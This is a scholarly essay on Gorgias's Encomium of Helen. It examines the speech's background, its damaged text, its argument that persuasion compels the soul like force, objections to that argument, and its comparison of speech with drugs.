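# Gorgias's Encomium of Helen and the claim that speech acts on the soul like a drug

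## Background: Gorgias, the sophists and the blame laid on Helen

The *Encomium of Helen* is a speech in Greek prose by Gorgias of Leontini, a Sicilian teacher of public speaking who lived from about 485 to about 380 BC. In Greek legend, Helen, the wife of King Menelaus of Sparta, went to Troy with the Trojan prince Paris, and the Greeks fought a ten-year war to get her back. Gorgias lists four things that could have made her go (the gods, physical force, speech and love) and argues that she is blameless whichever it was.

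Scholars have focused mostly on what Gorgias says about speech. He argues that if someone talked Helen into leaving, she was as helpless as if he had dragged her aboard a ship, and the persuader is to blame. The general claim, called the compulsion claim here, is that persuasive speech forces the soul, so the persuaded person is not to blame. Gorgias supports it by comparing speech to drugs, but he does not make clear how informing a hearer differs from overpowering her.

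### A teacher for hire

Gorgias was a sophist, a paid travelling teacher of speaking and other skills, and the profession was new in his lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) explains that the word had once meant any sage or expert, and took on this narrower sense in the fifth century BC, when richer cities began to want schooling beyond letters, arithmetic, music and gymnastics. Democracy added to the demand, above all in Athens, where a man needed to speak well to succeed in politics or defend himself in court. The customers were wealthy young men, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)*. The sophists lectured on many subjects, including natural philosophy, but Kahn's *Sophists* (1998) ranks rhetoric, the art of swaying assemblies and law courts, as the most important. They had no organisation or common doctrine,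 so what one sophist believed about persuasion is poor evidence for what another believed.

Ancient sources disagree about how much Gorgias earned. The historian Diodorus put his fee at 100 minas, a figure that the newsletter essay *Plato on "Therapy" and "Flattery"* repeats. This was 10,000 drachmas, when a skilled workman earned about one drachma a day. But Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric some fifty years younger than Gorgias, used him as an example of how little sophists earned, as Spatharas (2001) notes in *Gorgias*, an edition of the surviving texts with a commentary. Much of the other information about his life is anecdotal. There was a golden statue of him at Delphi, and in 1876 archaeologists dug up the base of another at Olympia, which his sister's grandson had dedicated. He also had a brother, Herodicus, who was a physician, which may be relevant to Gorgias's comparison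 of words to medicines.

The best-attested event of Gorgias's life is his embassy to Athens in 427 BC, when Leontini, under threat from its neighbour Syracuse, sent him at the head of a delegation to ask for help. The date comes from Thucydides, who does not mention Gorgias, and Plato identifies him by name. He was then close to sixty. In *Helen's argumentative coherence and the didactic element of Gorgias' rhetoric*, Engler (2025) follows an ancient account in which his exotic style dumbfounded the Athenians, and imagines that he planned his debut carefully, perhaps down to the purple clothes. Spatharas is more cautious, noting that this is the one visit on record but that no ancient source says it was his first.

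Gorgias also worked in many places outside Athens. He spent time at a court in Thessaly and spoke to crowds at Delphi and Olympia, and the citizens of Argos disliked him enough to penalise anyone who attended his lessons. Athens is prominent in accounts of the sophists partly because of Plato. *Sophistic Method and Practice* (2020) points out that he wrote about the sophists there because he worried about their influence on the city's young men. Gorgias's visit in 427 BC introduced him to the people whose books survive.

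Gorgias's listeners heard prose with the sound effects of verse: clauses of matching length, rhymes at the ends of clauses, and opposites set side by side. George Kennedy's English version, *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* (1972), keeps some of these effects, as in the claim that Helen, if taken by force, ought to be "pitied rather than pilloried". Aristotle reports that pupils learned such speeches by heart. He granted that this was quick but complained that it taught them no method. The *Helen* may well have been one of the speeches they memorised.

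### Helen before Gorgias

Isocrates tells the story at length in his own *Helen* (translated by J. A. Freese). The rulers of Greece came to Sparta to court Helen and swore to help whichever of them won her if anyone tried to take her from him. Later three goddesses asked Paris, also called Alexander, to judge who was the most beautiful. Hera offered him the kingdom of all Asia, Athena offered victory in war, and Aphrodite offered Helen. He chose Helen. When she left Sparta with him, the oath bound the suitors to help her husband, so a private injury led to a war.

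Poets had been arguing over Helen's part in the Trojan War for centuries. In Homer's *Iliad*, Helen reproaches herself bitterly, while Priam, the king of Troy, tells her that he blames the gods and not her. Soon afterwards she refuses to go to Paris's bed, and Aphrodite threatens her until she obeys. Sappho, writing around 600 BC, uses Helen to argue that the finest thing on earth is whatever a person loves. In her poem, Helen left an excellent husband and gave no thought to her child or her parents, because something led her astray, probably Aphrodite, though the papyrus is too damaged to be certain. Sappho neither condemns Helen nor acquits her. Stesichorus, a Greek poet of Sicily in the sixth century BC, spoke ill of Helen and, according to legend, went blind for it. He is said to have recovered his sight by composing the *Palinode*, a retraction in which she never sailed to Troy.

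So a Greek who wanted to excuse Helen could already blame the gods or love, or deny the facts. In their surviving lines, none of these three poets excuses her by saying that words overcame her. Vase painters came closer, since they often placed Peitho, the goddess of persuasion, beside Helen and Aphrodite. Spatharas concludes that most of the causes Gorgias gives were traditional and that his reasoning about them was new.

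Gorgias describes the tradition as far more hostile to Helen than it was. In Kennedy's translation of §2, the inspired poets unanimously condemn her. That is false as a history of Greek poetry, given Priam's speech and Stesichorus's retraction. A more literal translation, *Gorgias' Helen*, attributes the unanimity to people who have listened to Homer, for whom her name has become "a byword for calamities". That claim is easier to believe, and it gives Gorgias what he needs, a settled popular opinion to overturn.

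### The state of the text

The *Helen* is fewer than 2,000 words long in English, and editors divide it into 21 numbered sections. It is one of two complete speeches by Gorgias that survive, along with the *Defence of Palamedes*, an imaginary courtroom speech by a Greek hero on trial for treason.

Gorgias's *Encomium of Helen* can be dated only to the late fifth or early fourth century BC. Engler places its performance at the embassy of 427, but concedes that the ancient evidence on its circumstances allows only speculation, and cites the German editor Thomas Buchheim for a date before 415. Other scholars have tried to date it by its likeness to Euripides's tragedy *Trojan Women*, in which Helen defends herself. Spatharas considers this unreliable because no outside evidence shows which work came first. Isocrates replied to the speech around 370 BC, so it must be earlier than that.

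The Greek text is in poor condition. According to MacDowell's *Gorgias, Alkidamas, and the Cripps and Palatine Manuscripts* (1961), it rests entirely on two medieval manuscripts, one from the fourteenth century, now in London, and one from the twelfth, now in Heidelberg. Francesco Donadi, who edited the speech in 2016, compared all 38 surviving copies and proposed a more complicated family tree, with the London manuscript as the better witness. The review of his edition, *Gorgias. Helenae encomium* (2017), explains that the text is hard to repair because ancient authors hardly ever quoted the speech, leaving almost nothing to check the manuscripts against. Editors have also damaged the text by adding words wherever a parallel seemed to be missing, because they knew Gorgias loved parallel clauses.

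Section 12, where Gorgias compares persuasion with compulsion, is one of the most important passages in the speech and one of the worst preserved. Kathleen Freeman's English summary, *Encomium on Helen* (1948), simply marks the text as corrupt. Kennedy has Gorgias say that persuasion has the form of necessity but not the same power, while Spatharas has him say that it lacks the appearance of compulsion but does have the same power. These readings are close to opposite on the point that the compulsion claim needs, so it would be unwise to base an interpretation of the whole speech on one phrase of §12.

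### Isocrates's complaint

An encomium is a speech of praise. In the fifth century the word mainly meant a poem honouring someone's victory, so Gorgias was taking on a poet's task when he used it for prose. The *Helen* is also a display speech, which a speaker performed to show his skill rather than to win a vote or verdict.

Isocrates thought that Gorgias had got the genre wrong. In §§14–15 of his own *Helen*, just after mocking people who write praises of bumblebees and salt, he commends an unnamed writer for choosing so distinguished a subject. But he says the writer made a slight error, because he claims to have written an encomium and "has rather composed a defence of her acts". Isocrates explains that a defence is for people accused of injustice, while praise is for people who excel in something good. His wording echoes the last sentence of Gorgias's speech, and Spatharas sees no other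 candidate for the unnamed writer.

The complaint that Gorgias wrote a defence rather than an encomium is accurate. He praises Helen's birth and beauty in §§3–4, but nearly everything after that is defence. He announces in §2 that he wishes to free the accused of blame, and in §8 he uses the Greek verb for pleading a case. This may not be an error, and Isocrates, who promises real praise, himself spends some twenty sections of his own speech on the hero Theseus. Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, reads Gorgias's *Helen* as more an encomium of speech than of Helen.

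Isocrates's observation matters for the question of blame. Gorgias accepts that Helen went to Troy but denies that she was responsible for it, so he has to explain what moves people to act.

### The speech in outline

- §§1–2: Praise and blame should go where they are due. Gorgias will clear Helen by bringing some reasoning to her case.
- §§3–5: He praises her parentage and her beauty, declines to retell a story that everyone knows, and turns to the causes of her voyage.
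- §6: He names the possible causes and deals with the gods, whom no human being can resist.
- §7: He deals with physical force. The abductor did wrong, and Helen suffered it.
- §§8–14: He deals with speech. He describes the effects of poetry (§9) and of incantations (§10), and how little people remember, grasp and foresee (§11). He compares persuasion with force (§12), gives astronomers, courtroom speakers and philosophers as examples (§13), and ends with drugs (§14).
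- §§15–19: He deals with love, which enters through the eyes. His examples include soldiers who run at the sight of enemy armour (§16) and the pleasure of paintings and statues (§18).
- §§20–21: He declares Helen acquitted on every count, and calls the speech an encomium for her and a plaything for himself.

Speech takes up seven of the 21 sections, while the gods and physical force get about one each.

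### The Greek words

A handful of Greek words carry the argument, and several have no exact English match. The phrases in the table come from Kennedy's translation.

| Greek | Meaning | In the speech |
|---|---|---|
| *logos* | speech, argument or account; also reason and ratio | "Speech is a powerful lord" (§8) |
| *peitho* | persuasion; also a goddess associated with Aphrodite | "persuasion, when added to speech" (§13) |
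| *bia* | physical force | "by force reduced" (§6) |
| *ananke* | necessity or compulsion | "vote of Necessity" (§6) |
| *doxa* | opinion or belief, as opposed to knowledge | "opinion is slippery and insecure" (§11) |
| *psyche* | the soul: whatever in a person believes, feels and desires | "the condition of the soul" (§14) |
| *pharmakon* | a drug: a medicine, a poison or a magic potion | "the power of drugs over the nature of bodies" (§14) |
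| *apate* | deception, including the willing deception of a theatre audience | "deceived her heart" (§8) |

The Greek of §8 uses the verb related to *apate*, and the word Kennedy translates as "heart" is *psyche*. *Logos* is the hardest of these terms to translate. It is usually rendered as "speech", which is generally safe, but a Greek audience could also hear "reasoning" in it. Gorgias plays on this in §2 when he offers to add some *logismos*, or reasoning, to his *logos*.

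### How early it is

Spatharas calls the pages on speech one of the earliest theoretical accounts of how speech affects its hearers. They can only be called one of the earliest surviving accounts, because the other sophists' writings are almost entirely lost and an older sophist such as Protagoras may have argued something similar. The *Helen* has no firm date, so it cannot be placed with confidence before the *Trojan Women* either.

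Others had put persuasion and compulsion side by side before Gorgias. Herodotus tells how the Athenian commander Themistocles, demanding money from the island of Andros, announced that his city had come with two great gods, Persuasion and Compulsion. Themistocles treats them as two separate ways of getting what he wants, whereas Gorgias argues from how speech affects a hearer that they are equivalent for the purpose of blame. No earlier surviving text is known to make that argument. His reasons have very little to do with Helen in particular, and Spatharas observes that parts of them would fit numerous other cases.

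## The argument that a persuaded Helen was forced

Gorgias never sets out his case as a formal proof, but it separates into steps fairly easily.

1. Helen sailed to Troy because the gods, fortune or necessity willed it, because someone took her by force, because someone persuaded her with speech, or because she was in love (§6).
2. By nature the stronger leads and the weaker follows. A god is stronger than a human being, so if a god sent Helen, the god is responsible (§6).
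3. When one person forces another, the one who uses force does wrong and the one who suffers it is unfortunate (§7).
4. Speech that persuades a soul compels it to believe the speaker's words and to approve of the deeds (§12).
5. So a persuader does wrong, as a kidnapper does, and people are mistaken to blame the person he persuades (§12). If speech moved Helen, she was unlucky and did no wrong (§15).
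6. Love is either a god, whom no weaker being can resist, or a human sickness, which is a misfortune (§19).
7. Whichever of these causes it was, Helen is not to blame (§20).

Steps 4 and 5 are the compulsion claim. Engler points out that the whole argument also needs the premise that nobody is responsible for what they do under coercion, which Gorgias never states.

The manuscripts leave love out of the list of causes in §6, and editors have added it. Barbara Cassin rejected the addition, and Otto Immisch thought the missing word was "sight". Engler suggests that Gorgias left love out to keep his audience in suspense about the cause most of them had in mind. The disagreement makes little difference to the argument, because Gorgias calls love the fourth cause in §15 and lists all four in §20.

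### From gods to force to speech

According to Engler, the two easy cases, the gods and violence, prepare the audience for the two hard ones. Hardly anyone in a Greek crowd believed that a mortal could resist a god. Gorgias names fortune and necessity alongside the gods, so that a pious listener and one with a taste for natural philosophy could both agree. Violence is just as easy, because if a man dragged Helen away, he committed the crime and she deserves pity. By §8 the audience has twice accepted the inference from "something stronger moved her" to "she is not to blame", and Gorgias only has to show that speech is stronger than Helen too. Engler admits that the inference is a little quick even for violence and the gods, since courts assign some responsibility for unintended killing, but a man performing for a crowd could leave that out.

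The principle that the stronger leads the weaker has worried some readers. The German scholar Wilhelm Nestle took it as evidence that Gorgias was an immoralist. Spatharas disagrees, because saying that a god's power excuses a human being is very different from saying that a strong man may do as he likes. The next step of the argument supports Spatharas, since Gorgias excuses Helen if a stronger man carried her off but still wants that man punished.

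Bieda (2024), in *Querer, poder y fortuna en el Encomio de Helena de Gorgias*, observes that the causes also move steadily inward. Fate and the gods are entirely outside Helen. A kidnapper is outside her too, but he is human, and she might in principle have stopped him. Speech works on her soul, and love enters it. The closer the cause gets to Helen, the harder it is to treat her journey as something that happened to her. Bieda thinks a persuader is more effective than a kidnapper, because the persuaded woman goes by herself, believing that she is doing what she wants. This describes the power of persuasion well, but it also shows what is wrong with comparing persuasion to kidnapping, since a kidnapped woman does not want to go.

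Greeks usually treated persuasion (*peitho*) and force (*bia*) as opposites. Spatharas cites Lysias, a speechwriter in Athens, who says that beasts overpower one another by force, while human beings should define justice by law and convince each other by argument. Engler quotes Guido Calogero, who says that for Gorgias's contemporaries this pair of words distinguished tyranny from democracy and slavery from freedom. So although Gorgias had relied on common opinion in his arguments about the gods and the kidnapper, he could not do so here.

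Gorgias moves from persuasion to force by asking, in §12, what prevents us from concluding that Helen came under the influence of speech against her will, just as if someone had taken her by force. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who sees a difference. He then supports the comparison by claiming that speech compelled the soul it persuaded.

### The damaged sentence in §12

The comparison of persuasion with necessity (*ananke*), which comes between the question and the reason, is badly preserved. The more literal translation of Gorgias prints only the fragments: something about the mind of Persuasion, a "necessity", a "form", and then "it has the same power". Immisch thought that an editor had to guess at the text or give up.

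The text of the preceding question is also damaged. Spatharas thinks only its general sense can be recovered. He replaces a word for "hymns" with one for "speeches", and changes a phrase that seems to mean "though not young" to "unwillingly". Bieda keeps both the word and the phrase, so in his version songs entered Helen even though she was no longer a girl.

The versions of the comparison differ on two points. MacDowell's wording and that of André Laks and Glenn Most both come from Engler's article.

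| Version | Does persuasion look like necessity? | Is it as powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Yes | No |
| MacDowell | No | Yes |
| Spatharas | No | Yes |
| Bieda | No, it has the opposite reputation | Yes |
| Laks and Most | No comparison of appearance | Yes |

The argument succeeds if persuasion has the same power as necessity. A kidnapped Helen is excused because she faced a power she could not resist. On this premise, persuasion is just as irresistible, although it looks gentler, so a persuaded Helen is excused too.

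On Kennedy's version, persuasion resembles necessity but is weaker, so a listener could sometimes resist it. Gorgias could then claim at most that Helen deserves less blame, not that she "is wrongly charged". We do not normally excuse people for giving way to pressure they could have resisted, so he would struggle to acquit her fully just because persuasion, like necessity, involves one party acting on another.

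Kennedy's version is probably wrong. The two translations that repair the text least, the one with gaps and the one by Laks and Most, both have "the same power" with no "not". The next sentence is also evidence against it. Gorgias begins that sentence with "for" and says that speech compelled the soul, which would be a strange reason for thinking persuasion weaker than compulsion. The sentence is better preserved, and it would supply the fourth step of the argument even if the comparison were lost.

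### Love and sight

Gorgias's argument about love has the same structure as his argument about speech, with sight in place of hearing. We do not choose what things look like, Gorgias says in §15, and through sight they leave an impression on the soul. Soldiers who see an enemy in bronze and iron often run from a future danger as if it had already arrived, forgetting the law and the advantages of winning (§16). Other people have fallen ill or gone mad because frightening sights stayed in their minds (§17). Paintings and statues give pleasure, so sight can produce longing as well as terror (§18). Gorgias concludes that it is no wonder if Helen's eye took pleasure in Paris's body and passed on to her soul a desire that she could not fight.

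Gorgias finishes with a dilemma about love. If Love is a god, Helen could not have resisted him, by the earlier principle that the stronger leads the weaker. Engler notes that Gorgias here repeats the word *prothymia* (eagerness), which he had used for the will of the gods in §6. If love is a human disease, it is bad luck, because nobody chooses to fall ill.

The soldiers are a poor example for Gorgias's purpose. He says that they *often* run, which implies that some men see the same armour and stay. Greek cities did not simply excuse those who ran, and Athens prosecuted men for leaving the ranks. If people can be blamed for acting on fear caused by what they see, they may also be blamed for acting on desire caused in the same way.

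Calling love a disease gives Helen a better excuse, but it may explain only her feelings. Gorgias also needs it to explain why she boarded a ship, since many people fall in love without leaving home.

### A Helen who made up her mind

Arguments of this kind, which divide up the possibilities and deal with each in turn, depend on how well they list them. A note printed with the literal translation of Gorgias identifies the pattern as one of the standard forms of argument that Aristotle later catalogued. Spatharas calls Gorgias's list exhaustive, in the sense that a listener cannot easily think of another cause. Gorgias promises slightly less in §5, where he says that he will set out the causes that made the voyage likely. Spatharas also points out that the causes can overlap. Paris could have been both handsome and persuasive, and also had a god's support.

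But Gorgias offers no separate argument against the possibility that Helen compared Troy with Sparta and Paris with Menelaus, and decided to go. He rejects it in half a sentence of §19, saying that she did not go "by the plans of the mind". Livio Rossetti, who reads the speech as a disguised treatise on the limits of the will, concedes that Gorgias omits Helen's share of the responsibility. Engler replies that a treatise would have had to discuss it, while a display speech could drop it to be more persuasive. This explains the omission, but the argument still doesn't rule out that Helen chose to go.

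A defender of Gorgias could say that the list already covers a Helen who deliberated. Anyone choosing between two husbands has to rely on what people have told her and what she has seen, so her decision came from speech and sight. This reply makes the list complete, but it also applies to every other decision. Either the list has a gap, or its causes are so broad that finding one behind an action does not help us judge whether the person is to blame.

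### Believing and going

In Plato's *Philebus* (58a), a young man called Protarchus says he often heard Gorgias rank persuasion far above the other arts, because it makes everything its willing slave without using force. This seems to contradict §12 directly, because it is unclear how people who were willing could have been compelled.

Plato may have been exaggerating. Charles Segal, whose 1962 study is still the orthodox account of the speech, thought he was, but believed the two statements could be reconciled. Spatharas emphasizes the slavery. On his reading, Gorgias meant that persuasion is as effective as physical violence, and the slaves' willingness does not make them any freer.

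Futter has a neater solution, which separates two uses of the verb "persuade". One person can persuade another *that* something is true or persuade her *to do* something, and she can be fully persuaded that something is true without being moved to act. Futter applies the necessity to Helen's belief and the willingness to her action. Helen cannot help it when Paris's words change what she believes. Since her beliefs shape what she wants, she then goes to Troy willingly.

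Futter has some support in the text. Gorgias's own examples in §13, such as astronomers who replace one opinion with another, are about changing minds. In the speech as a whole, Gorgias also aims to make his audience believe something about Helen, not to make them do anything. Futter uses this against Segal, who describes how the pleasure of the words first makes the listener receptive and emotion then drives him to act. Segal's account would explain how Helen came to leave, but it omits the step in which she becomes convinced of something.

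The first half of Futter's solution is plausible. Someone who hears rain on the roof cannot decide to believe that the night is dry. But we wouldn't say that the rain forced her to take a cloak. Almost all our beliefs, even the true and sensible ones, have causes we did not choose. If that amounted to force, a sound proof in geometry would be one of the most coercive kinds of speech. Spatharas quotes Martin Ostwald's remark that necessities compel people because they see no viable alternative. A persuaded Helen can still see the alternative of staying in Sparta, but she has come to think it is worse.

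The Greek of §12 makes this easy to overlook. In Kennedy's English, speech forces the soul "to believe the things said and to approve the things done", and Helen could have done both without going with Paris. In the version by Laks and Most, the soul has "to obey what is said". Either translation is possible because the Greek verb can mean obey, trust or believe, as Spatharas explains, drawing on Richard Buxton's work on *peitho*. So a Greek audience could pass from "she could not help believing him", which Gorgias argues for, to "she could not help going with him", which his defence needs, without noticing that these are two claims.

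Futter's solution makes Gorgias consistent but removes Helen's original excuse. If she went willingly, she cannot plead force. She would have to plead something closer to ignorance, that she acted on a belief she could not help having. Sometimes this is a good defence. A nurse who gives a patient poison because a trusted doctor labelled it as medicine has done nothing wrong. But the nurse was mistaken about a fact, and Helen presumably knew the relevant facts, including that she was married to another man. If Paris's words changed anything, they probably changed her view of what was worth having, and people are much less ready to excuse that kind of mistake.

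Even a mistake about the facts excuses someone only if they were not careless in making it. Futter notes that the acquittal depends on assuming that Helen was not to blame for being persuaded. Gorgias comes nearest to defending this assumption in §11, where he says that people remember, notice and foresee so little that on most subjects they can rely only on opinion (*doxa*). This is a fair point about astronomy or the distant past, but it is less convincing about a decision to leave one's husband.

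### Everyone else who was ever persuaded

The most common objection to the compulsion claim is that it excuses far too many people. Echeñique (2012), in *El Encomio de Helena y la responsabilidad moral*, argues that the concept of force unifies Gorgias's cases, because he treats persuasion, emotion and perception as analogous to it. Echeñique concludes that if the argument works, we are morally responsible for practically none of our actions. It is hard to see how Gorgias could avoid this conclusion, since speech, feeling or perception lies behind almost every action.

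Paris is an awkward example, because Gorgias needs him to be guilty. He is the obvious candidate for the kidnapper in §7 and the persuader in §12, yet he could use most of Helen's defence. In the legend, Aphrodite persuaded him by promising him Helen, and when he reached Sparta he saw a woman whose beauty, according to §4, filled a great many men with desire. He could therefore cite the gods, speech and love, which are three of the four causes. Gorgias could answer that Paris planned what he did, and he seems to recognise that some people act by design when he contrasts the constraints of love with "the devices of art" in §19. But then design is a fifth cause, and Gorgias needs a reason for assigning it to Paris and not to Helen.

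Rickert (2023), in *Gorgias's Encomium to Helen as an Existential and Protreptic Logos*, argues that the order of the four causes is cyclical and allows graded distinctions about responsibility. Gorgias does repeat the causes in reverse in §20, from love back to the gods. Degrees of responsibility would also help keep the argument from excusing Paris and others too easily. But in §20 Gorgias acquits Helen completely, whichever cause applies.

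If speech compels belief, Helen's accusers ought to go free as well. Gorgias rebukes them in §2 for lying and for their ignorance, but they got their opinion of her from the poets, and he says in §9 that poetry is simply speech with metre. They could not help believing what they heard. Engler similarly asks whether Gorgias is treating his own audience unjustly if persuading people is a way of forcing them. Engler answers that every act of persuasion contains some violence, and that even Plato allowed philosophers to force people with their questions. That sounds right, but it makes persuasion a much milder offence than the one for which Gorgias condemns Helen's persuader.

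Suppose an Athenian juror votes to convict an innocent man of murder because the prosecutor talked him into it, and the man is executed. Whether the juror did wrong depends on how the prosecutor persuaded him. If the prosecutor bribed several witnesses to tell the same false story, and the juror listened carefully to both sides, most people would blame the prosecutor and feel sorry for the juror, as Gorgias would.

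Now suppose that the witnesses were honest and their evidence favoured the defendant, but the prosecutor described the victim's death so vividly that a juror stopped caring who was responsible. This juror had the evidence he needed. His anger explains his vote and may make us judge him less harshly, but he failed in his job of weighing that evidence. A juror who enjoyed the prosecutor's performance and ignored the defence altogether would be worse still. All of these men might be equally convinced that the defendant was guilty. Gorgias asks only whether speech convinced them, so he has to excuse them all.

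Futter's distinction does not settle the juror's case either. The juror could not help believing that the defendant was guilty, and he cast his vote voluntarily. But jurors are supposed to vote according to what they believe. If this one did anything wrong, he did it earlier, when he decided how closely to listen and how much to trust the speaker. Whether he is to blame depends on whether he took reasonable care, and he could have been careless even if, by the end of the speech, he had no choice about what to believe.

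### If only deception excuses

Gorgias could narrow his claim. In §8 he introduces the case of speech by supposing that it "persuaded her and deceived her heart", so perhaps the excuse covers only people whom someone has deceived. It would then protect the juror who heard false witnesses, but not the angry or inattentive ones. Honest advice would not be a kind of force, and Gorgias would not be wronging his audience, provided that he is telling the truth, as he claims to be in §2.

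It is not certain that Gorgias intended this. Bieda takes the "and" in §8 to mean "that is", so that to persuade Helen just was to deceive her. Kennedy translates §11 as saying, more broadly, that everyone who persuades does so by making up a false argument. If Gorgias meant that, an excuse limited to deception still covers all persuasion. Spatharas objects that the Greek of §11 is an exclamation about how many people have persuaded how many others with false speech, not a claim about all persuaders. He thinks Gorgias emphasises deceit because it would have been foolish to emphasise the honesty of Helen's seducer. His reading allows for honest persuasion, and it is the only one of these on which limiting the excuse to deception makes sense.

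The narrower claim still fits badly with §12, because nothing there depends on falsehood. Gorgias says that speech compels the soul by persuading it, and a true speech can persuade as well as a false one. If Helen is excused because she was deceived, the comparison with kidnapping is no longer needed, and she becomes the victim of a fraud, which is a respectable but much more ordinary defence. It also requires Paris to have lied, but Gorgias declines in §5 to tell the story and never says what Paris told her.

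### Helen in the passive voice

All these defences clear Helen by making her less of an agent. Spatharas observes that in §12 Gorgias uses active verbs for the persuader and passive verbs for Helen, as he did for the kidnapper and his victim in §7. Bieda describes the effect as a return to full passivity.

A feminist reader has reason to approve of §7 and object to §12. In §7 Gorgias says that if a man raped Helen, he is the criminal and she deserves pity, and he says it against people who had made her name a curse. In §12 he treats a Helen who agreed to go the same way. If agreeing after persuasion is no different from being carried off, Helen's consent makes no difference, and she escapes blame only because she could not have made the decision herself.

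Robert Wardy, whose 1996 interpretation Spatharas discusses, thinks that this passivity is deliberate and extends beyond Helen. In Greek, *psyche* (soul) is feminine and *logos* (speech) is masculine, so the "he" who persuades and the "she" who gives way at the end of §12 could be Paris and Helen, or speech and the soul. Wardy connects this with a Greek assumption that the female is passive and shaped by a male force. He suggests that perhaps every male citizen who yields to a speaker suffers the same humiliation, and "the successful orator performs physical rape".

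Spatharas accepts that the pronouns may refer to both pairs but finds the rest unimaginable. He replies that Greeks did not think of persuasion only as something men do to women, and he takes his evidence largely from Buxton. The ancient writer Athenaeus mentions a prostitute named Peitho from the temple of Aphrodite at Corinth. In one well-known story, Helen herself bared her breasts and so persuaded Menelaus not to kill her.

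These examples are good evidence about Greek ideas of persuasion in general, but Wardy's claim is about this speech, in which Helen never persuades anyone. She is most active in §4, where she arouses desire in her suitors, and Gorgias attributes even that to her body. Wardy is less convincing when he infers from the grammar that Gorgias deliberately humiliates male citizens, since *psyche* was the ordinary Greek word for the soul and Gorgias did not choose its feminine gender.

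## The comparison of speech with drugs

Gorgias's audience thought of persuasion as the opposite of force, so in §§8–14 he tries to explain how words could overpower anyone. In §8 he calls speech a powerful lord that performs the most divine deeds with a tiny and completely invisible body. He says it can stop fear, take away pain, cause joy and increase pity.

The Greek word for "lord" is a political term for a man who holds power over others. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, compares this with a line in Euripides's tragedy *Hecuba* in which Persuasion is a tyrant. The tiny body is more puzzling. Łapiński thinks it could be a stream of invisible particles or just the speaker's tongue. According to Futter, Segal suspected an allusion to Empedocles, a Sicilian philosopher who held that things give off effluences, which enter our sense organs through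 pores of the right size. We can follow the argument without choosing between these readings, since in each of them something very small has a very large effect, as a few drops of poison do.

### Poetry and spells

Gorgias's first evidence is poetry. People who hear it shudder with fear, weep with pity and feel a mournful longing, although the fortunes that move them are other people's (§9). Plato describes the same reaction in the *Ion*, where a professional reciter of Homer says that his eyes fill with tears at the sad passages and that his audience weeps with him. He watches them carefully, because he will earn money if they cry and lose it if they laugh.

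Since Gorgias defines poetry as speech with metre, he treats the power of poetry as a power of speech in general. This does not follow, because the power may come from the metre, just as wine intoxicates because the grape juice has fermented. Gorgias can answer this objection for his own kind of prose. Łapiński, following W. J. Verdenius, points out that it kept the rhythm, repetition and alliteration of verse, so that people enjoyed being persuaded by it. The argument from poetry therefore works best for speeches that sound like the *Helen*, and we do not know whether Paris spoke that way.

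Theatre audiences are also weak evidence that speech compelled Helen. A man who weeps for a captive queen on stage doesn't climb up to rescue her. Poetry is good evidence that words can make us feel things we did not decide to feel, but Gorgias needs evidence that they can make someone act, as Helen did when she left home.

Gorgias next says that incantations bring pleasure and remove pain (§10). Their power, he says, joins with the soul's opinion (*doxa*) and enchants, persuades and changes it by sorcery. Greeks used spells to attract lovers and to treat the sick, often together with drugs. In Euripides's *Hippolytus* (428 BC), a nurse tells a lovesick woman that there are spells and words that charm, and promises to find a drug for her disease. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates offers a leaf that cures headaches only if the patient also hears an incantation, and explains that the incantations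 are beautiful words.

Gorgias adds that there are two arts of sorcery and magic, which are errors of the soul and deceptions of opinion. The Greek nouns rhyme (*hamartemata* and *apatemata*), and Łapiński takes the rhyme to suggest that verbal trickery turns into human error. Łapiński also compares *apate*, deception, with *ate*, the blindness that Homer's gods send. In the *Odyssey*, Helen blames her flight on *ate*. If Łapiński is right, Gorgias keeps this excuse but blames a speaker instead of a god.

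Scholars disagree about what the two arts in §10 are. Barnes (2022), in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, reviews proposals that include poetry and incantation, oratory and incantation, and poetry and prose. He rejects them all and argues for a single process with two stages, in which speech deceives opinion and opinion then misleads the soul. Drake (2021), in *The Compulsion of Bodies*, finds two kinds of sorcery, one that works on opinion through language and one that works on feeling through perception. Barnes's reading fits the passage better, because Gorgias has just described a spell acting on opinion and does not discuss sight until §15.

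Barnes thinks that we take in speech through opinion, as we take in visible things through the eye. He traces this idea to *On Not Being*, a treatise in which Gorgias argues, perhaps ironically, that nobody can communicate anything, since words are not the colours and sounds they are about. Near the end of one surviving summary, Gorgias concedes that if speech is a thing at all, we must take it in through a different organ from the one we see with. Barnes thinks that opinion is that organ in the *Helen*, which would explain the phrase "eyes of opinion" in §13. He admits that Gorgias never explains how opinion communicates with the soul. In §11 Gorgias also calls opinion an adviser to the soul, which helps Helen's defence less, because we can overrule an adviser, whereas we can't help seeing what is in front of us.

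### Purges and humours

In §14 Gorgias compares speech with drugs by means of a proportion:

$$\text{power of speech} : \text{condition of the soul} = \text{arrangement of drugs} : \text{nature of bodies}$$

The Greek for "has the same ratio" is "has the same *logos*", so Gorgias is also making a pun. In a proportion, only the two relations have to match. Two is to four as 50 is to 100, though two is not much like 50, so Gorgias need not think that a speech is a kind of substance. He adds that different drugs draw different humours out of the body, and that some end disease and others end life. In the same way, he says, some speeches cause pain, others delight, frighten or give courage, and others, in Freeman's summary, "drug and bewitch the soul" with a harmful persuasion.

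Greek doctors blamed many illnesses on an excess of one of the humours, the fluids of the body, and gave purgatives such as hellebore to expel it. *On the Nature of Man*, a treatise from about Gorgias's time that survives under the name of Hippocrates, lists the humours as blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. According to the treatise, a drug for phlegm or bile makes the patient vomit that fluid, because each drug first attracts the fluid most like itself. If a purge for bile is too strong, the patient then vomits the other fluids in turn and finally pure blood. Gorgias does not say how many humours he believes in, but his sentence assumes this kind of medicine.

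The comparison gives Gorgias several things his argument needs. Drugs have specific effects, so by analogy a skilled speaker can choose to cause fear in one audience and courage in another, which makes him responsible for the result. Drugs also act physically, so comparing speech to them makes its influence less mysterious. Most importantly, drugs work without the patient's agreement. A purge keeps working even if the man who took it changes his mind. In the *Odyssey*, Helen secretly drugs the wine of her husband and his guests, and anyone who drinks it will shed no tears that day, even if he sees someone kill his brother.

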